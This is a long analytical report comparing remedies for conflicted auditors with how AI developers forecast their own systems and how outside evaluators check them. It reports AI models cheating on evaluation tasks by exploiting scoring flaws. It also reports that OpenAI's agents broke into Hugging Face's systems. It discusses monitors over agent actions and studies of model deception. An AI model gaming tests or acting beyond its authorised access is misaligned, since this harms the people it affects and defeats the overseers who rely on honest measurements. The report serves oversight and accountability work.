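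Vandennieuwenhuysen also studied how eight large Dutch companies chose their auditors. Regulators had tried to reduce managers' influence, but managers remained involved at every step. The companies used scorecards to formalize the process, then chose largely based on whom they expected to work well with. Rotation ends a company's relationship with one auditor, but the same managers may choose the next one.

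### When New Zealand refused to reuse an adviser

A regulator can also weigh a verifier's knowledge against its independence case by case. New Zealand's Takeovers Panel approves the independent advisers who report to shareholders on a bid. Bidders who fail to gain full control sometimes make a second offer, and the Panel must then decide whether the first adviser may report again. The Panel's *The independence of advisers when successive offers are made* (2007) describes two cases where the Panel approved the same adviser and one where it refused.

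The Panel said that the refusal did not reflect on the adviser's competence or integrity. The two reports would have come close together, and the company's business and prospects had not changed significantly in between. Reusing the adviser would have saved the most work in these circumstances, but they also made the second report likely to repeat the first. The new offer was above the top of the adviser's earlier valuation range, so the adviser could hardly have called it too low without admitting that the range was wrong.

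This was also the last report shareholders would receive before the bidder began compulsorily buying them out. Some might have had a right to object to the price, and a second firm's valuation could have helped them decide whether to object. The Panel also considered more generally whether shareholders would benefit from hearing from a different firm.

The Panel now expects to refuse the same adviser when a cash offer closely follows an earlier one and is likely to end in compulsory purchase. It offered no evidence that new advisers produce better valuations, but its reasoning also makes sense for forecasts. The first verifier's knowledge is most useful for a routine update after the business has changed, while a new verifier helps most when little has changed and people are about to make a decision they can't reverse.

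### Bans on selling advice and cooling-off periods

The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts restrict the other services that American auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they check. A ban on selling advice to these companies removes verifiers' hope of selling it later and keeps them from having to judge their own advice.

There is only weak evidence that banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit makes them more truthful. Sarbanes-Oxley included such a ban, but researchers cannot separate its effect on auditing from the effects of the Act's many other measures. In Gujarat, new rules improved reporting even though auditors still had to recommend pollution controls to each plant as part of the audit. This suggests that auditors can give some advice and still report honestly, but a separate consulting contract worth more than the audit could be a much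 stronger temptation to misreport.

A ban also deprives auditors of some knowledge, because a firm that advises on a company's budgeting learns where the company's forecasts tend to go wrong. If audits pay badly, a ban may drive away good auditors too. Many of Gujarat's most reputable auditors were already leaving auditing to concentrate on consulting.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a verifier and a company it checks. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The wait makes a job offer less useful as a reward for leniency, but it also means the company goes a year without someone who knows its accounts well.

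The case for cooling-off periods rests mainly on reasoning, and some indirect evidence suggests that a short wait is not enough. Chinese audits tended to be worse when two auditors shared school or regional ties, which do not fade in a year. This evidence is indirect because cooling-off rules concern ties between an auditor and a client, not between two auditors.

### Legal liability

Fines, lawsuits and the loss of a licence increase R, the verifier's loss if exposed, but they do little to deter false reports if exposure is unlikely. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, but it rarely examined the reports closely.

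Duflo and colleagues argue in a companion report that a regulator could not make up for rare checks with very harsh penalties in practice, even though this could work in theory, because the law limits the penalties and rare checks are easier to corrupt. An auditor whose whole future depends on one back-check has a strong reason to bribe the back-checker and only one person to bribe.

Liability is harder to apply to forecasts, because a court must decide whether a missed forecast was wrongly approved or just unlucky. It also has less effect on verifiers who sincerely believe a biased forecast. Fear of a lawsuit can push forecasts too low, as it may have done in London prospectuses. But under stricter liability rules, a company can keep a verifier who knows the business.

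### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure tells readers about a verifier's tie to the forecaster but leaves the tie in place. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. The SEC's policy on outside reviews of projections relies on it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People generally discounted biased advice too little, even after learning about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers who had given a warning felt freer to exaggerate and had a reason to if they expected listeners to discount what they said.

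Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can harm readers even when it makes them more sceptical. Suppose a company is worth £10 million and a conflicted adviser values it at £12 million. A reader who trusts the adviser overestimates the company's value by £2 million. If disclosure leads the adviser to say £14 million and the reader to subtract only £1 million, the error grows to £3 million.

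*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both motives for exaggeration. It also found that people who don't discount biased advice enough can be helped by seeing it side by side with unbiased advice. For a company's forecast, this would mean publishing an independent estimate next to it.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce its perverse effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection is serious for auditing. If most biased auditors believe what they say, as Moore and colleagues argued, readers who look for deliberate lies will not find them.

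In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied the disclosure of conflicts of interest by advisers who had reputations to protect. The advisers gave clients information about the value of jars of coins and gained if clients overestimated a particular jar. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

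Competition had the opposite effect in Gujarat, where it helped to produce cheap, false reports. This is probably because the plants chose the auditors, while the regulator relied on the reports. In the coin experiment, the clients relied on the advice themselves, so they had a reason to seek out honest advisers. Like the Gujarat plants, companies that publish forecasts usually choose their own verifiers, so competition is unlikely to replace disclosure in their case.

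### The remedies compared

Any remedy that brings in a new verifier loses some knowledge of the business. The table compares that loss with the evidence that each remedy makes verifiers more truthful.

| Remedy | Tie it addresses | Cost in knowledge | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Hope of being rehired; also prevents shopping for an approval | High where a business is hard to learn; longer assignments reduce it | Strong as part of the Gujarat package, untested there on its own |
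| Payment from a central pool | Fees from the reporting party | Little | Strong as part of the same package, untested there on its own |
| Back-checks | None directly; they make exposure more likely | None | Strong as part of the package, tentative alone; less useful for forecasts |
| Bonus for accuracy | Fees that reward a favourable report | None | Suggestive for pollution; slow and noisy for forecasts |
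| Mandatory rotation | Familiarity and dependence on one client | High in the first years | Mixed, and weak where the client picks the successor |
| New adviser for a second offer | Commitment to an earlier opinion | Low if little has changed since the first report | A regulator's reasoning, with no test of results |
| Ban on selling advice | Hope of other work; checking one's own advice | Moderate | Weak |
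| Cooling-off period | Earlier employment and the hope of a job | Low to moderate | Weak and indirect |
| Legal liability | Any tie, if exposure is likely | Little | Weak where checks are rare or bad luck is a plausible excuse |
| Disclosure | None; it only informs readers | None | Mixed; it can make advice more biased |

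## What do AI developers forecast about their own systems, and who decides whether they were right?

Accuracy bonuses and penalties for bad approvals work only if someone can eventually compare a forecast with the result. Audited accounts show whether a profit forecast was right, but there is no equivalent for forecasts of an AI system's abilities or safety. The developer that makes such a forecast therefore often defines its terms, takes the measurements and announces whether it came true.

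### Four kinds of claim

A capability target states what a developer's systems will be able to do by a certain date. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that by September 2026 the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant, and that by March 2028 it would have an AI researcher that could do more.

Unlike a target with a date, a looser projection often can't be proved wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if the trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. If no system can do such tasks that year, Anthropic can say that the trend did not hold.

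Developers also state that a system has not reached a dangerous level of ability, or will not reach it soon. They usually define these levels in their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard", a stricter set. This is partly a forecast, because it implies that nobody will get the model to do what the stricter safeguards are meant to prevent.

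In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the new policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had first promised, which made it harder for outsiders to check what the company had ruled out.

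Claims about safeguards are forecasts that protections will work once a system is in use. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company oversees its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, all the agents' actions first pass through an automatic monitor. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

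Readers care about these past figures because they want to know whether the monitor will stop a dangerous action next month. They can't tell from a low blocking rate, because the agents may rarely misbehave or the monitor may miss most of what it should catch. To find out, testers would have to plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitor stopped.

Commercial forecasts most resemble the profit forecasts in takeover bids. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Anthropic projected annualized revenue of $20–26 billion for the following year. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, so the figure depends on the month chosen, and a year's audited accounts can't directly show whether the forecast was right. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and listed companies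 must publish audited accounts, which at least limit how far such a figure can differ from actual revenue.

A developer about to sell shares gains if investors believe its systems will soon be very capable but not dangerous. Faster progress makes the first claim easier to believe and the second harder. The developer therefore has an incentive to overstate progress when it forecasts capability and understate it when it forecasts danger, even when both forecasts rest on the same data.

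### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached its target of building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition is clearer than "intern-level", but it leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, might qualify. Some help is consistent with the name, since human interns need supervision too, but without a limit on that help, OpenAI could have announced success for a wide range of results.

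OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person about one working day at most, while the definition also includes tasks that take a few days. The six-month average includes older systems, though, so the systems of September may have needed less help.

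OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 20, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 40. The published success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI does not state in its post how many tasks it excluded for this reason.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat overall success rate could be compatible with OpenAI's claim if researchers were giving agents harder work. Suppose that in January 80% of tasks are short, and agents complete 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones. By July, half the tasks are long, and agents complete 88% of the short ones and 52% of the long ones. The agents have improved at both, yet their overall success rate is 70% in both months.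 Outsiders would need the individual task records to know whether something like this happened at OpenAI.

Other figures in the announcement measure how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

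OpenAI published several facts that weaken its case, including the intervention rate, and called its measurements preliminary. It also warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these figures suggest. These admissions deserve extra weight, as a tied verifier's refusal does. The announcement is therefore good evidence that agents do a lot of hours-long research work at OpenAI, often with help, but weaker evidence that they can do the days-long tasks in the definition.

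An outside test gives some idea of what similar systems can do elsewhere. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, earned 65% of the available marks on average. This does not test OpenAI's claim, because the work was different and a model can earn marks for an unfinished task. But Epoch held the models to the standards it expects of its own staff, and it had not promised that they would pass.

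### The share of research that Claude leads

In its September post, Anthropic also introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

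Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work.

Epoch designed the scale, so Anthropic could not define "leads" to suit itself. But raters still have to decide whether a person directed a task closely or only supervised it, and the result depends heavily on those decisions. If Claude had actually led 15% of the work, a rater could reach 26% by rating about one in eight of the remaining tasks as AL4. Claude may also overlook the same problems when rating the work as it did when doing it.

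The increase is more believable than the exact level, because a rater that was equally generous in February would probably have found more than 1% then. This argument fails if Anthropic used a different rater for the earlier period, or if agents now keep fuller records of what they do.

Anthropic could back-check the index by having people from outside the company rate a random sample of the same records. It plans to let embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to that of its risk staff, monitor the index.

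### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

A more serious question for Anthropic's safety policy is whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research. If AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up research further, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, that it had found no sustained doubling of research speed.

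The company's earlier evidence was thin. Its February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff members to conclude that the risk from automated research was low. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the survey's size and framing, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR's criticisms were of the argument, and do not show that the conclusion was wrong.

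Anthropic later relied more on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. If the score starts rising faster, progress has accelerated. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic used this method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that progress had sped up, but attributed this to advances by human researchers, not to AI. The summary also warns that the score depends on which benchmarks are included, and that few of them are hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely.

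Later estimates were higher. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the later Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7 times, still less than a doubling.

METR then made its own estimate. For about 11 weeks up to late October, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the benchmark index but got a higher figure than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

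METR also estimated that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

| What is measured | Speed-up | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | No |
| The same index with newer, unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Uncertain |
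| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | About half the plausible range says yes |
| The part caused by AI, if its share is 80% | About 1.8 times | Not quite |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Yes, but for individuals |

The staff estimates come from informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, they were double what staff using the Claude Mythos 5 model had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be only about 1.8 times as fast. METR was therefore sceptical of staff surveys both when they supported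 a low estimate of the risk and when they pointed to very rapid acceleration.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. It warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The index also measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become.

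Outsiders cannot repeat METR's full assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This criticism is stronger than METR's criticism of the February report, because it concerns the conclusion as well as the argument.

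Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is open to interpretation. After reading the policy and METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR could measure the acceleration, but Anthropic still decided what the measurement meant for its policy.

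### Cheating and test set-ups

Even when an outsider tests a finished model, a scoring choice can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. METR is best known for its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a programmer about eight hours.

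Models sometimes cheat on such tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, handling cheating differently in each, and did not consider the figures robust.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the model's 50% time horizon is below eight hours. If the evaluator leaves out the tasks with cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than eight hours. A developer that had forecast a horizon of at least eight hours would be wrong under the first rule and right under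 the other two.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the model can be trusted to do. But a model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule could understate its abilities. That would be a problem for someone checking whether those abilities had reached a dangerous level.

Some forecasts exceed what existing tests can measure. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR could not use the same tasks to confirm or refute a forecast that a model would reach 40 hours.

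The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on its ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day. Humans can solve all of the test's environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available as it works.

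OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the second score. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare different developers' models under the same conditions. The second harness may better show what OpenAI's customers can do, since they can use its features too. Neither score is false, but a forecast that Astra would reach 90% would have failed with one harness and succeeded with the other. If the developer chooses the harness after seeing both scores, it can pick the one that confirms its forecast.

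### Who pays for the benchmarks

Benchmark makers can also have ties to the developers whose systems they test. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that Epoch AI created with professional mathematicians. OpenAI funded the work, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

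Epoch replied in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. To check the results independently, Epoch was also preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

This tie differs from an auditor's fee because the problems have definite answers, which left Epoch little room to mark OpenAI's models leniently. The greater danger is that a developer with the solutions could train a model on them, or use them to decide which version of a model to present. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. A verbal promise is weak protection, but the separate problem set gives outsiders a real test. If a model did much better on the problems OpenAI had seen than on equally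 hard ones OpenAI had not seen, outsiders would have reason to suspect that access had helped.

Epoch has also taken money from another developer, Google DeepMind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method for combining many benchmarks into one measure of progress, acknowledges the company's financial support. Epoch's capabilities index uses this method, and Anthropic and METR used a version of that index to measure the speed of Anthropic's research. OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a classification that Epoch had developed.

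Epoch, which receives funding from two large developers, has shaped much of how the industry measures itself. Funding from Google DeepMind gives Epoch no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and Epoch disclosed it in the paper. Epoch also published its code, so anyone can rerun the method on public test scores. Outsiders cannot use it to check Anthropic's acceleration, because Anthropic keeps the scores of its unreleased models private.

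## Who checks AI developers' claims today, and how independent are they?

Outsiders need a developer's permission to check figures it keeps private. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving that permission to embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would too.

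By December 2026, Anthropic had announced arrangements with three evaluators and OpenAI with four. Each developer chose its own evaluators, just as companies in UK takeover bids choose their own accountants. The evaluators differ in how much they can see, whether they can publish without permission, and what other business they do with the developer.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works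 on similar risks.

Anthropic does not give the evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of its models. It worries that the design could leak because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it.

Concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR also tests OpenAI's models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which confines information to a closed group within METR. METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents those colleagues from pointing out what the team has missed. In two security incidents earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models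 and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a cut goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed text.

These terms are better than the ones behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic. For that work, Anthropic had a general right to redact non-public information, as Infobae reports, and it used that right heavily. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. He defended the cuts by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development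 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That reason is sensible, but it would cover nearly any detailed evidence about the causes of acceleration. If the categories fixed in advance include such evidence, the new terms will make little difference on this subject.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should have expertise and be independent, meaning that it should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic invited METR.

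### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The highest tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and it has published a pilot review of the previous report.

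If evaluators in this tier reviewed ten chapters and found serious faults in three, and Anthropic approved only the favourable reviews, the public would see seven reviews and no serious faults. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers could not tell from the published reviews alone. Anthropic also says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review. This is a sensible way to build trust gradually, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic now.

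The consulting firm Accenture has much closer business ties to Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would also evaluate Claude. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads this work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

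For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, it would prefer that governments or a pooled fund eventually pay. With a pooled fund like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, the fee would no longer tie Accenture to Anthropic. But Accenture would still earn money from helping other companies use Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt its sales.

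Accenture as a whole is unlikely to depend on Anthropic, since its revenue is about $70 billion a year. But Faculty's evaluators and the staff who sell Claude-based services may both have a lot to lose if Accenture lost Anthropic's business, like a local audit office with one large client. On the other hand, Accenture has seen how businesses use AI, which a small research group may know little about.

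The partnership includes a self-reported forecast that Anthropic and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's press release carries the standard legal warning that such statements are not guarantees. The two companies also describe the investment differently. Anthropic says it will build capacity in evaluation, while Accenture says it is for AI safety, which could be much broader. By 2031, spending on safer software for Accenture's own clients might count toward the total under Accenture's description but not under Anthropic's.

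### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used outside testers long before it had embedded ones. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers all of them money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that this compensation never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviewed and approved the testers' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts.

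Under the contract excerpted in that post, anything a tester learned by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester needed written permission before publishing it. The contract's terms were also confidential, as they were in Epoch AI's FrontierMath deal.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

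Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the most detailed published terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from the team because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

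Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it could also keep out a fact that only two or three employees know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI refused.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, study versions of the model saved during training, and read records from OpenAI's monitoring. The agreement for a wider assessment of the monitoring systems is only preliminary.

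Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses to find misaligned behaviour after training. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The two organisations plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and covering more models. Transluce therefore has future work and access to lose, just as SecureBio could lose the possible expansion of its access to Anthropic's models.

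Goodfire, which develops methods for examining what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps to correct a model and then reports on whether the model behaves well, it will be assessing its own work.

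He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But a possible later sale would still be a far larger incentive than any assessment fee.

### The seven arrangements compared

The developer selected the evaluator in every row below. For several of its assessments, OpenAI also approves the individual team members, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI has a general policy of offering payment, but the policy does not show what it pays each assessor in this round.

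| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication | Other dealings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, without customer data, legal advice or model design | METR, subject to redactions it can challenge | Free model use; several earlier reviews; also tests OpenAI's models |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Has also tested OpenAI's models |
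| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access planned, narrower at first | More limited rights than METR has | Sells services built around Claude |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI offers pay | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and confirmation of what staff say | Has tested earlier OpenAI models |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Models and records from one training run | Unclear for this round | Free model use; several earlier reviews; also works inside Anthropic |
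| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI offers pay | Selected models, alignment tests, safety documents and approved staff | No results on internal-only models | Further assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI offers pay | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI and publishes some findings | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to independence as auditors define it. METR takes no fee, has extensive access and can publish unfavorable findings. Accenture and Goodfire have the strongest commercial reasons to please the developer they are checking, so their approval should add less confidence than METR's. Their reviews still deserve attention, because a serious fault they reported publicly would be especially convincing.

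### Narrower access than Altman promised

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said the November agreements fell well short of that, and the terms confirm several of their objections. The engagements are short, the assessors see selected material, and OpenAI limits whom they can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

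Access to Slack matters because a document prepared for an assessor contains only what the company thought to include. An outsider reading ordinary messages may discover that engineers doubted a safety test weeks before anyone wrote it up. Interviews can also reveal what documents omit, and Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might therefore say nothing.

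OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

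The reply shows that the rules are less rigid than they appear, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pact between the US government and AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI also admits that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

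Mother Jones called OpenAI's control over the assessments incompatible with a truly independent investigation. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit is a reason to discount the magazine's tone more than its evidence, because readers can check its main facts about access against the assessors' announcements.

The magazine also described an earlier investigation that shows how little outsiders can do in a few days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. The three investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, with so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their view had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

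Apollo's six people will have about 24 person-months between them. This should allow a far deeper check, even with the limits on access.

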